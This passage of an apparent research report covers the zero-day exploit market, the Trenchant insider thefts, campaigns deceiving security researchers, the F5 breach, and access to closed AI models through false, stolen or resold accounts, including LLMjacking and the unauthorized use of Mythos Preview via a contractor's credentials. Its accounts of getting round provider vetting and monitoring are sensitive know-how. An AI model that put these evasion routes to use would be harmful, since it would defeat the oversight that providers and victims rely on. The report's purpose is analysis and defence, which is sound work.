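| Windows, no action by the user | $1m | $1m | – |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 | – | – |
| Linux, from ordinary user to full control | $100,000 | – | – |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | – | – |
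| Home router | $50,000 | – | $3,000–25,000 |

Prices vary mostly because some exploits are much harder to build than others. Taking over an up-to-date iPhone without the owner touching anything requires a chain of several flaws, and few people can build one. Price also depends on how long an exploit is expected to keep working, because a buyer is paying for months of use. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and routers are underpriced, since a single one can give a spy access to hundreds of organisations. They are underpriced relative to their usefulness, but price also depends on supply, and many more researchers can break into a router than an iPhone.

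Software makers also buy flaws. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, with bonuses that could more than double it again (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). The $2 million is still less than half of what Crowdfense advertises for an iPhone exploit, but a researcher who sells to Apple can talk about the work afterwards and doesn't have to wonder who is using the flaw.

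The highest public offer came from Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that says it sells only to customers outside NATO. In September 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for some phone exploits, when the top prices listed by Zerodium and Crowdfense were $2.5 million and $3 million. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said those lists were outdated and his rivals were probably paying more, according to SecurityWeek. In March 2025 Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for an exploit against the messaging service Telegram.

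Evidence of actual sales is much harder to find. Crowdfense claimed in 2018 that it had paid $4.5 million for four exploits in two months. The best evidence of what Operation Zero pays comes from the prosecution of one of its suppliers.

### The thefts at Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In 2016 he joined one of two small exploit firms that the American defence company L3Harris bought in 2018 and merged to form Trenchant. When he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, he had already been stealing from the company for two and a half years.

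In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and offered Operation Zero an exploit. Over the next three years he sold it at least eight exploit components, all meant only for the US government and selected allies. Each had its own written contract. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* takes the terms from court papers, and they closely resemble Hacking Team's. Operation Zero paid after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working or Williams supplied updates. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

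Three of the prices are public: about $240,000 for the first item, $2 million for the second in December 2023, and $500,000 for the last in June 2025, of which $300,000 was due at once and the rest in two later payments. The eight contracts together promised a little over $4 million, so the other five items must have averaged roughly $250,000. All these prices are far below the $20 million in the advertisement. Williams received only about $1.3 million of the promised total, in cryptocurrency, partly because the FBI caught him before the last instalments arrived. Public documents don't show whether Operation Zero also held back payments because exploits had stopped working.

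Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years.

The department puts the loss to Trenchant at $35 million. That figure seems to have come from Williams, who told FBI agents that two of the eight items were worth about that much. Trenchant gave the court its own figures under seal. In May the judge cancelled the hearing on those figures and ordered Williams to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The $35 million is therefore a rough estimate of lost sales and doesn't measure the damage done with the exploits,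 which could be far larger or quite small.

### What went wrong inside the company

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protects against outsiders. But Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the network, and he took the code out of the Sydney and Washington offices on a portable drive.

The company didn't notice until October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant then confirmed that a seller abroad was offering a component of one of its products. It opened an internal inquiry, and the person running it reported to Williams. The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the network, though it found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer over a video call, and the company later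 fired the developer. Colleagues told him he was suspected of stealing exploits for Chrome. He denied it and said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

He also kept selling until June 2025, sending the last item days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. At that meeting he explained how an insider could most plausibly have taken the code, describing the method he had used himself. The agents confronted him in August with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

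Three ordinary controls might have stopped this sooner. A company can require two people to approve any copying from an isolated network, and it can send the logs to someone who doesn't report to the administrators. Most importantly, it can assign a leak investigation to people who had no access to the leaked material. Public documents don't show whether Trenchant had the first two controls, but it plainly lacked the third.

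Screening and good pay were not enough to prevent Williams's thefts. He had spent years in national security work, and in 2022 he would probably have passed the kind of screening that some AI companies now apply to users. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the period of the thefts. His lawyer and family described depression, exhaustion and money worries, while prosecutors pointed to more than $700,000 spent on holidays. Neither account suggests that a higher salary would have helped much.

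His lawyer also argued that the items were commercial products, which Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission, and that nothing proved he knew they would reach the Russian state. The first argument seems to conflict with the Justice Department's statement that the items were meant exclusively for the United States and its allies. The second may be right, but he chose a buyer that advertised the Russian government as a customer. He also learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, and he later sold at least one more item.

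### The sanctions, and what is still secret

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies. The five include Advance Security Solutions, a second broker that operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, and Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. In its announcement (reposted by digicat as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*), the Treasury confirmed that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The State Department added sanctions under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets, which it had not used before.

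The measures freeze any property that the targets hold in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. A researcher in the United States who sells Operation Zero an exploit now risks prosecution, even if the exploit is her own work. The measures probably have less effect on a Russian firm that pays in cryptocurrency and doesn't sell to NATO countries. The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

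Prosecutors have never said which products the eight items attack, and the statements on the harm the items caused are sealed. The unauthorised user's name and the route by which code reached South Korea are not public. Prosecutors said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*, but they have not publicly identified any victims. The exploits may still work if the makers of the affected software have not learned of the flaws, and it is unclear whether they have.

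### Do criminals buy zero-days?

The Treasury's sanctions list includes Kucherov, but the Treasury says only that he had a past "work relationship" with Operation Zero. His listing suggests a link between the firm and ransomware, though the Treasury does not say that Trickbot bought anything.

Criminals offer zero-days to one another. In 2016 the security firm Trustwave found a seller on a Russian-language forum asking about $95,000 for a flaw that let someone with existing access to a Windows machine take full control of it. The seller wanted the forum's administrator to hold the money until the buyer was satisfied, an arrangement that served the same purpose as a broker's acceptance test. According to *New Zero-Day Exploit Hits the Malware Market* (Loeb, 2016), fear of being cheated held this trade back. A forum advertisement is also weak evidence of a sale, and some sellers are frauds.

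The clearest recent case of advanced exploits reaching criminals is an iPhone hacking kit that its makers called Coruna. It contains 23 exploits in five complete chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) identifies three successive users in 2025. In February a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of the kit against selected targets. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group had planted the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year a criminal group in China put the whole kit on many fake finance sites, where it infected visiting iPhones and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets.

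Google concludes that there is probably an active market in "second hand" zero-days but says it doesn't know how the kit changed hands. It could also have been stolen or leaked. The kit works only on versions of Apple's software up to December 2023, so the criminals were attacking people who had not updated their phones for about two years. An old exploit chain is good enough for an attacker who wants as many victims as possible and doesn't care who they are, and it probably costs much less than a new one.

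Cl0p, a Russian-speaking extortion group, has repeatedly stolen data in bulk using zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It exploited file-transfer products, including Accellion's in 2020, GoAnywhere and MOVEit in 2023 and Cleo's in 2024, and then Oracle's business software in 2025. The MOVEit attack alone hit more than 2,000 organisations. The investigations firm Kroll found traces in old server logs suggesting that the group had been experimenting with the MOVEit flaw since July 2021, almost two years before the attack.

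No public evidence shows that Cl0p paid anyone for these flaws. The Kroll finding doesn't prove that Cl0p's members discovered them, since a buyer would also test an exploit before using it. Cl0p's attacks on a series of similar products make in-house research more likely, but a single regular supplier could also explain the pattern. The group could afford to buy exploits, since Crowdfense's price of $100,000 for a firewall exploit is less than many companies pay in a single ransom.

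### What cheap discovery does to the trade

The published price lists are too old to show any effect of AI. Crowdfense's dates from 2024 and Zerodium's is older, while Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Williams contracts also ended before then, in June 2025. The discussion of prices below therefore rests on argument, though there is some 2026 evidence on costs and patching.

The simplest expectation is that a larger supply of exploits will lower their prices. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, and Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for the core of Linux for under $2,000. That exploit used a known flaw, so the comparison leaves out the cost of finding a new one, but it suggests that sellers of such exploits will face many more competitors. The market has had a glut before. *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing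 iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020) reported that Zerodium had temporarily stopped buying some iPhone exploits in May 2020 because researchers had sent it too many. That glut didn't last, and four years later Crowdfense was offering $5 million or more for an iPhone exploit chain.

Defenders' use of the same models has the opposite effect. An exploit that a broker holds today loses most of its value if a model finds the flaw next month and the maker fixes it. By the middle of the decade, faster updates from Apple and Google had already shortened exploits' useful lives and raised brokers' risk, according to ForkLog. Large technology companies were fixing flaws by the hundred in November 2026, and some of those flaws were presumably in somebody's stockpile. A broker who expects exploits to stop working sooner should pay less up front and spread the rest of the payment over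 more months. A broker whose exploit still works after everybody else's has been patched can charge more for it.

Exclusive rights to a flaw may lose the most value. They are worth paying for only if other people are unlikely to find the same flaw, and two teams that run the same model on the same code are quite likely to. A researcher who promises not to sell a flaw to anyone else can't guarantee that no one else has used the model to find it.

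These pressures probably won't affect all exploits and buyers equally. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, so a complete iPhone chain may well keep its price for longer than a router exploit. An agency with a capable model has less need of a broker for the easier targets, but one that can't get such a model still has to buy. Limits on access to AI could therefore send some business to firms like Operation Zero, though no evidence published so far shows that this has happened.

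## Deceiving security researchers and stealing what they hold

An attacker who can't find a flaw and doesn't want to buy one can steal it from someone who has already found one. The victim may be an individual researcher or a software company with a list of unfixed flaws in its own products. Attackers have also copied exploits that a rival used against them.

### What a researcher has worth stealing

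The researcher who found the flaw in Parcel has a description of it on her laptop, along with a file that crashes the program and perhaps a working exploit. She also has the scripts she used to search the code and notes on other parts that looked wrong but that she hasn't checked yet. A thief who copies all this skips the slow, uncertain work of finding the flaw. Copying leaves her files in place, so she may never learn of the theft.

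If a researcher has already reported a flaw to the software's maker, an attacker who steals her work has only a short time to use it before the maker fixes the flaw. Researchers who write exploits for governments or brokers are better targets, since they don't plan to tell the maker. Microsoft's *ZINC attacks against security researchers* lists "private offensive security researchers" among the people a North Korean group targeted, along with penetration testers and staff at security and technology companies.

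A security researcher's contacts are also useful to attackers, because other researchers open the files she sends them. If she does penetration tests, she probably has clients' passwords and confidential reports on their security weaknesses. YesWeHack, a security-testing company that attackers nearly tricked this way, points out in *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026) that breaking into a researcher's computer can give attackers access to far more than that computer.

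That computer is often easier to break into than an accountant's. Security software tends to treat exploits as malware, so people who work with exploits switch it off or loosen its settings. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys makes this point in Computer Weekly's *North Koreans using new zero-day to target security researchers*, and adds that an intruder could monitor what the researcher's organisation was studying.

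### The invented researchers of 2021

In January 2021 Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, exposed a campaign against security researchers. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, attributed it to a group backed by the North Korean government. The hackers had created Twitter profiles for several invented researchers and set up a research blog. The blog analysed flaws that were already public, and some of its "guest" posts were by real researchers who didn't know whom they were writing for.

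On 14 January the hackers posted a video that seemed to show a working exploit for a flaw Microsoft had just fixed in Windows Defender, its antivirus program. Viewers commented that the video was fake, and the hackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

Once a target was talking to them, the attackers proposed working on a flaw together, an ordinary suggestion between researchers. Then they sent a project file for Visual Studio, a program for writing software. The project contained source code for an exploit, along with malware that ran when the researcher built the project. Alejandro Caceres, who owns the security firm Hyperion Gray, opened one of these files, but only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one. The Stack reported that he came to no real harm. He was annoyed that a friend had vetted the sender, and he offered $20,000 to anyone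 who could identify the person.

Other victims only followed a link to the blog. Shortly afterwards a backdoor was running on their computers, even though Windows 10 and Chrome were fully updated. Weidemann couldn't say how the hackers had got in and asked readers for information. They appeared to have used a zero-day, since the software was up to date. In March, Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers* reported that researchers had since caught the group using a zero-day in Internet Explorer. The Record described the first wave as using zero-days in Chrome, Internet Explorer and Windows 10.

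Microsoft discovered the campaign separately, after its security product detected an attack in progress. The company attributed the attacks to the North Korean state with high confidence, according to Security Affairs.

The hackers soon tried again after they were exposed. On 17 March they opened a website for SecuriElite, supposedly a Turkish company that sold penetration tests and exploits. Two new LinkedIn accounts posed as recruiters for antivirus and security companies, one of them for a firm called "Trend Macro". Google had not seen the site deliver malware, so it may have discovered the new campaign before the attacks began.

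### Months of conversation, then a zero-day

In September 2023 Google warned of a new campaign, probably by the same hackers. They approached researchers on X (formerly Twitter), and Computer Weekly reports that they also had an account on a Mastodon server with more than 18,000 members, many of them prominent in security. They were more patient this time. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a months-long conversation with one researcher about shared interests.

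After the first contact, the hackers moved to an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, WhatsApp or Wire, where the social network could no longer see what they sent. They sent a file only after they had built a relationship. The file contained an exploit for at least one zero-day in a popular program. The exploit checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, then sent the hackers information about the computer and a screenshot. Google reported the flaw, and the program's maker patched it on 12 September.

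The hackers also published a tool that could compromise researchers they had never contacted. People who study a program without its source code look for its "symbols", the names and labels that help them understand it. Software companies publish many of these, and the hackers' tool, GetSymbol, downloaded them from Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and Citrix. It could also download and run any code the hackers chose. They put it on GitHub in September 2022 and updated it several times, and it had been public for almost a year when Google exposed it. Google advised anyone who had run it to make sure their system was clean, which would probably mean reinstalling Windows.

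Google established how the hackers approached people and how their malware got in, but it did not publicly establish what they took. Neither Weidemann's account nor the 2023 report mentions a stolen exploit. When the second campaign became public, Google promised more information about the campaign's goal, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers target security researchers with new zero-day*. The updated version of the report from the end of October links to an analysis of the exploit but still does not mention stolen research.

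The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was more definite about the motive, saying in *Threat Actors Targeting Cybersecurity Researchers* (2021) that the hackers wanted "to steal information, including exploits and zero-day vulnerabilities". The notice refers readers to the reports by Google and Microsoft and offers no evidence of its own, so it's better read as a judgement about the hackers' aim than as confirmation of a theft.

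The best evidence for that judgement is that the hackers risked a zero-day on security researchers, who are among the few people likely to notice one and analyse it. Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered $1.5 million for an exploit against Chrome on a desktop computer. North Korea may find its own exploits for much less and may have no easy way of selling them, but a group that uses one on a single laptop presumably expects to find something valuable there. That could be cryptocurrency or a way into the researcher's employer, but the hackers picked people who search for flaws and asked to search with them, so they were most likely after flaws. They may have learned some of what they wanted from the conversation itself, since a researcher who discusses a problem with a colleague for months reveals a lot without any malware.

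### Exploit code that attacks the person who runs it

Other attackers deceive researchers without befriending them first. When a serious flaw becomes public, security companies rush to write a check that tells customers whether they are exposed. The quickest way is to start from a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw) that somebody has already posted on GitHub. Attackers therefore post malware disguised as a proof of concept for the new flaw.

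The trick is old, and researchers at Leiden University showed in 2022 that it was common. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes one of the larger cases, tracing 49 booby-trapped repositories, or online code folders, to one unidentified attacker. Several contained a real and probably working exploit, with the malware hidden in the middle of a 45,000-line file. Services that automatically collect links to exploit code had listed some of the repositories, which made them look more trustworthy. The malware copied the keys to servers and Amazon cloud accounts. Datadog reports hundreds of victims in its summary but dozens in its detailed findings. Some victims were apparently criminals, because the attacker also got more than 390,000 WordPress logins from people who seem to have stolen them.

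In January 2025 Trend Micro described a fake exploit for a Windows flaw that stole the data of whoever ran it. Kaspersky, another security company, later found 15 GitHub repositories containing fake exploits, apparently written with the help of generative AI, according to TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories*. A language model can now write a plausible description of a new flaw within minutes of the announcement, a task that used to require some knowledge.

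YesWeHack encountered a more careful version of this deception on 25 June 2026. Its staff had just published a check for a flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a program for building websites, when someone on GitHub suggested they write another and pointed them to two proofs of concept. The staff inspected the code before running anything. One repository's owner had opened their account two weeks earlier. The code required an unfamiliar package that was a month old, and that package required a second one, which contained the malware. The exploit was nearly clean, so reading it would have revealed little. The malware also stayed inactive unless it ran as part of the fake exploit, so a scan of the package alone found nothing. The person who made the suggestion had probably been fooled.

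YesWeHack and the security company Sekoia found at least seven such repositories dating back to November 2025, each built around a flaw that was in the news at the time. The malware takes browser passwords and cookies, records of typed commands, text notes and some databases, and its operators can fetch any other file. People or automated systems had downloaded the second package about 2,400 times, but that figure doesn't show how many computers the attackers got into. In March 2026 a Chinese researcher had already found closely related malware inside MDUT Extend, a tool that penetration testers use on databases. The tool's developers had evidently copied a poisoned exploit into it, so their users received the malware too.

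YesWeHack and Sekoia think one criminal is behind all seven. According to Cyber Security News, Sekoia later traced the operation back to at least 2023 and said that researchers attract such attacks because their computers may hold unpublished exploits. But the malware doesn't single out exploits. It collects what an ordinary password thief would want, plus notes, so research may not be the criminal's main target.

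Fake job offers also differ in aim. The false recruiters of 2021 claimed to be hiring for security companies. Contagious Interview, a much bigger North Korean scheme, targets software developers and job seekers in general, and much of what its operators try to steal is cryptocurrency. *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) reports, citing a warning by several governments, that the scheme infected over 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026. Security researchers can fall for it too, but its operators aren't looking for zero-days.

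### The theft from F5

A software maker's records can contain more unfixed flaws than any one researcher is likely to have. F5, an American company, makes BIG-IP, which large organisations put at the edge of their networks to direct traffic and control who gets in. According to The Hacker News (2025), F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers were inside its network. Later reporting established that they were linked to China and had been there for at least 12 months. F5 said in a securities filing that the hackers had reached the systems where it develops BIG-IP and where its engineers keep their notes. They took part of the source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on.

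F5 disclosed the break-in and released fixes on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The US Justice Department had asked it to delay the disclosure. During those 67 days, and perhaps for many months before, the thieves probably knew of flaws that customers could not fix.

The same day, CISA ordered US government agencies to protect their F5 equipment. In its directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), CISA warned that the source code could give the attacker a "technical advantage". The stolen list of flaws becomes less useful as customers install updates, but the attacker can search the code again for flaws that F5 hasn't found. The code has probably become more useful since the theft, because AI models such as Mythos Preview find flaws more easily when they have source code to read.

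A week after the announcement, F5's security chief wrote that the company had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the stolen flaws. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) also reported 24,000 downloads of the new versions. F5 had said it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or would let an attacker run code remotely.

F5 had rated one of the flaws it had just published as a way to crash BIG-IP's access control component, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager*, from New Zealand's NCSC, confirms that F5 raised the score to 9.8 in March 2026. It did so because the flaw also let an outsider run commands on the machine without logging in, and attackers were already using it. An engineer who had only seen Parcel crash could also have assumed that a crash was all the flaw could cause.

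Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concludes that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". They may have, but everyone could get the October patch, and five months is enough time for a skilled researcher to compare it with the old code and build an exploit. An attack before 15 October would point strongly to the thieves, but F5's advisory doesn't say when the attacks began, only that they came to light in March, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). The October patch worked, so customers who installed it quickly were safe unless someone had already broken in.

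AI is making collections like F5's larger and more common. Of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November 2026, it knew of patches for only about one in eight. Anthropic and the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, hold descriptions of the rest. No public report describes a theft of these records, but a spy who got into a few maintainers' accounts could collect findings without running a model.

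### Captured American tools

An intelligence service can also lose control of an exploit by using it. The code has to reach the target's computer, and a target who records the traffic may be able to rebuild the exploit from the recording.

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group called Buckeye had most likely recorded an attack by the Equation Group and built its own copies of the tools used in it. The Equation Group is the industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the US National Security Agency. Buckeye was using versions of the group's tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unknown, published a large set of them in April 2017. Buckeye therefore can't have got its versions from that publication. Its versions also differed from the published ones, and it didn't seem to have the control software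 that went with them.

In 2021 another security company, Check Point, reported that a Chinese group known as APT31 had copied a 2013 Equation Group exploit that gave an intruder full control of a Windows machine. APT31 made its copy in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. Check Point could not tell how APT31 obtained the original. The group might have captured it during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target or on another network APT31 was watching, or stolen it from the Equation Group's own systems.

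For more than two years, two governments could use the same flaw while Microsoft's customers had no defence against either. APT31 did not need to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it. Better security on the American side would have prevented APT31 from stealing the exploit from the Equation Group's systems, but not from capturing it on someone else's network.

### Whether access to AI makes researchers better targets

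Some AI developers run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a capable model with fewer cyber safeguards. A researcher's access to such a model is something new for attackers to steal. No public case shows an attacker choosing a victim to get this access, so the danger is an inference, but it requires few assumptions.

Current malware would need little or no change to steal access to AI models. People use these models through a browser login or an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service. The malware YesWeHack analysed takes browser passwords and cookies. The attacker Datadog tracked copied the settings in which programmers often keep API keys. Either could already have picked up access to an AI model by accident.

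A stolen account with access to an AI model lets an attacker skip the developer's vetting, and unlike a stolen exploit, it stays useful after the next patch. But the developer may notice the misuse and close the account, whereas nobody can take back a stolen exploit. The attacker might therefore search for flaws quickly before being noticed, or only read the researcher's past conversations with the model, which might look like normal use. Those conversations could describe flaws that the researcher and the model had found but not yet reported.

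Vetted access to AI models makes researchers more attractive targets, mainly for attackers who need the strongest closed models and can't pass the vetting themselves. A group that has a good open-weight model gains little from using a researcher's account. Researchers and companies that announce they have been accepted make it easier for attackers to choose targets.

### Protecting researchers and their employers

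The most useful precaution is to keep separate machines, physical or virtual. Weidemann recommended using one for general browsing, one for talking to other researchers, one for files from strangers and one for the researcher's own work. A malicious project file then ends up on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing, as it did with Caceres. CISA gave similar advice and told researchers to isolate the test machine from any network they trust.

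Separation takes effort to maintain, and YesWeHack admits that this is harder when work is urgent. A virtual machine also limits harm better than it reveals it, because some malware stays inactive when it detects one. A file that seems harmless in testing may still be dangerous on the machine where the researcher keeps her exploits.

A shared acquaintance or a long, pleasant exchange of messages is weak evidence of who somebody is. The 2021 hackers had a blog with posts by real people, and one had passed a friend's inspection. It is safer to reach the person through an employer or institution that the researcher has looked up independently. Zorz passes on advice from the maintainers of the Rust programming language to set up the video call oneself, so that the stranger doesn't choose the link. A quick test for code is to check the age of the account behind it and of every package the code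 requires, which was enough to make YesWeHack suspicious.

Employers can help by providing the spare machines and allowing enough time to check a proof of concept before anyone runs it. If a research computer has to go without normal security software, Dani advises at least keeping security logs so that the company can detect an intrusion and respond. Hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful, though they don't stop malware from using a session the researcher has already opened.

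Companies that hold details of unfixed flaws should also limit how many people and systems can read them. F5's security chief admitted that its controls had been "strong in some places and not in others", and the thieves found flaw details on a platform for engineers' general notes. A separate store that shows each engineer only the flaws they are fixing would have exposed less to an intruder, although it would not necessarily stop a trusted manager like Williams. Fixing flaws faster helps against both intruders and insiders.

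## Using closed AI models through false, stolen, resold or shared accounts

The developer of a closed model can refuse any customer, but it often can't tell who is using an account. People it has banned, or would never have accepted, can therefore reach the model through an account it does accept. Some lie when they open the account. Others steal one, pay a criminal reseller, break into a company's cloud account or use the credentials of somebody who works with the model.

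### What the provider sees, and who pays

| Way in | What the provider sees | Who pays | What usually ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false identity or purpose | A customer whose name, location or stated aim is untrue | The attacker | The provider notices the requests and bans the account |
| Stolen login or API key | A genuine customer whose use has changed | The account's owner | The owner or provider notices, and cancels the key |
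| Reseller | Many people's requests arriving through a few accounts | The buyer pays the reseller a little, and the accounts' owners pay the provider | The provider bans an account, and the reseller switches to another |
| Hijacked cloud account | A business customer that starts using AI models, or uses them far more | The business | Somebody notices the charges and shuts the intruder out |
| Insider's credentials | An approved user | The insider's employer or the developer | A tip-off or an investigation |

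False accounts are the easiest of these for a provider to investigate and close, because all the requests are in one place and closing the account hurts nobody else. The requests are still hard to judge, since a tester hired by Parcel's maker would ask for much the same things as an attacker.

When a thief uses a stolen API key, the provider's records show the activity under the key owner's account. Suppose a furniture shop uses a model to answer customers' questions, and a thief uses the shop's key to search Parcel's code for memory flaws. The provider could notice that this is odd for a furniture shop, but closing the account would cut off the shop's customer service, and the thief would move on to another key. The security company Symantec points out that attackers who work this way stay anonymous and avoid bans (reported in Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks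 at victims’ expense*).

A stolen account normally keeps its restrictions, so the thief gets the same model as the account's owner, including its cyber safeguards. An account in a trusted-access programme is much more valuable to someone looking for zero-days, but there are far fewer of those to steal.

The big cloud companies sell closed models alongside storage and servers, so attackers can use a stolen cloud account to reach these models even if its owner has never used AI. Fortinet's research team investigated a case in which hackers used a leaked administrator's key to an Amazon cloud account to subscribe to AI models, then ran up charges by using them (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*).

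Some intruders bring their own model and steal only the computing power to run it. Google suspects that UNC6508, a spying group linked to China, has done this inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, notes that running a model on a victim's systems also reduces outside monitoring. The intruder must have the model's weights, so vetting by Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect this practice.

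### The market in 2026

Security people call all this LLMjacking, which means using someone else's AI account or computing power without permission, usually at their expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the practice to May 2024 and says it has since grown into a criminal marketplace. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Techzine reports that Pillar Security, which discovered the campaign, traced it to three connected groups that found exposed AI systems, checked that the systems worked and sold access to them. A decoy that Symantec ran in the summer of 2026 logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. These figures count attempts on decoys, so they don't show how often attackers succeed against real systems.

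Google's threat intelligence researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, their chief analyst, John Hultquist, told the *Financial Times*. 龙's Chinese summary of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, adds that the most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. A 97% discount would reduce that to $6 a month.

Some sellers also guarantee access by replacing banned accounts for free, so a ban only briefly interrupts these buyers' access. Bans can still hurt the trade if providers find accounts faster than thieves can replace them, but nobody has published figures showing whether this is happening.

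The most detailed evidence is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. It draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's investigations business, handled during the year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. In one incident, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Antipov's Russian account of the report, *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60* (2026), connects this incident to a reseller that offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google estimated that traffic through this reseller cost the victim almost $1 million.

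Half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 a second, so they came from automated software, a large number of subscribers or both. The $1 million probably built up over a longer period. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover a $1 million bill.

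Google also sees criminals dividing the work. Some break in and collect keys, while others, whom it calls "LLM Mixers", pool the keys and sell access through their own servers. Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, in which they use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. However, victims notice LLMjacking sooner because it can raise their bills within hours, while cryptojacking raises them gradually.

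Most of this evidence shows a trade in cheap access to AI, and a subscriber paying $60 a month may only want help with programming. Bitsight, a security company, found evidence that stolen keys are used for hacking when it followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer supplies the keys, a list of targets and a spending limit, and the keys' owners pay for the scans.

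The seller claimed the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the claim, which came from the seller's own dashboard. A scanner's "finding" could be anything from a way in to an outdated version number, so an average of five per machine is weak evidence of how many machines an attacker could get into. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of its findings were accurate, and it expects criminals to start selling stolen keys solely to run such scanners.

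Resold access is risky for secret work because the requests pass through the reseller's servers. An intelligence service that searched Parcel's code this way would show a criminal what it was looking for, and perhaps the flaw itself. Criminal AI services also leak user data. A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. Resale suits criminals who want access quickly and have little to hide from one another, but a state with money and patience would probably prefer accounts it controls, either opened under false names or taken directly from a victim.

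Companies that want to copy a closed model by training another on its answers (distillation) also use large numbers of accounts.

### The uninvited users of Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, even though its accounts were the hardest to get that spring.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April. Its main source was an unnamed person who feared reprisal, but the reporters also saw documents, including screenshots, and a live demonstration of the model. The users were a handful of people in a private forum on the chat service Discord. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials to get in.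 They also used information from an earlier leak at another company to help guess where Anthropic kept the model.

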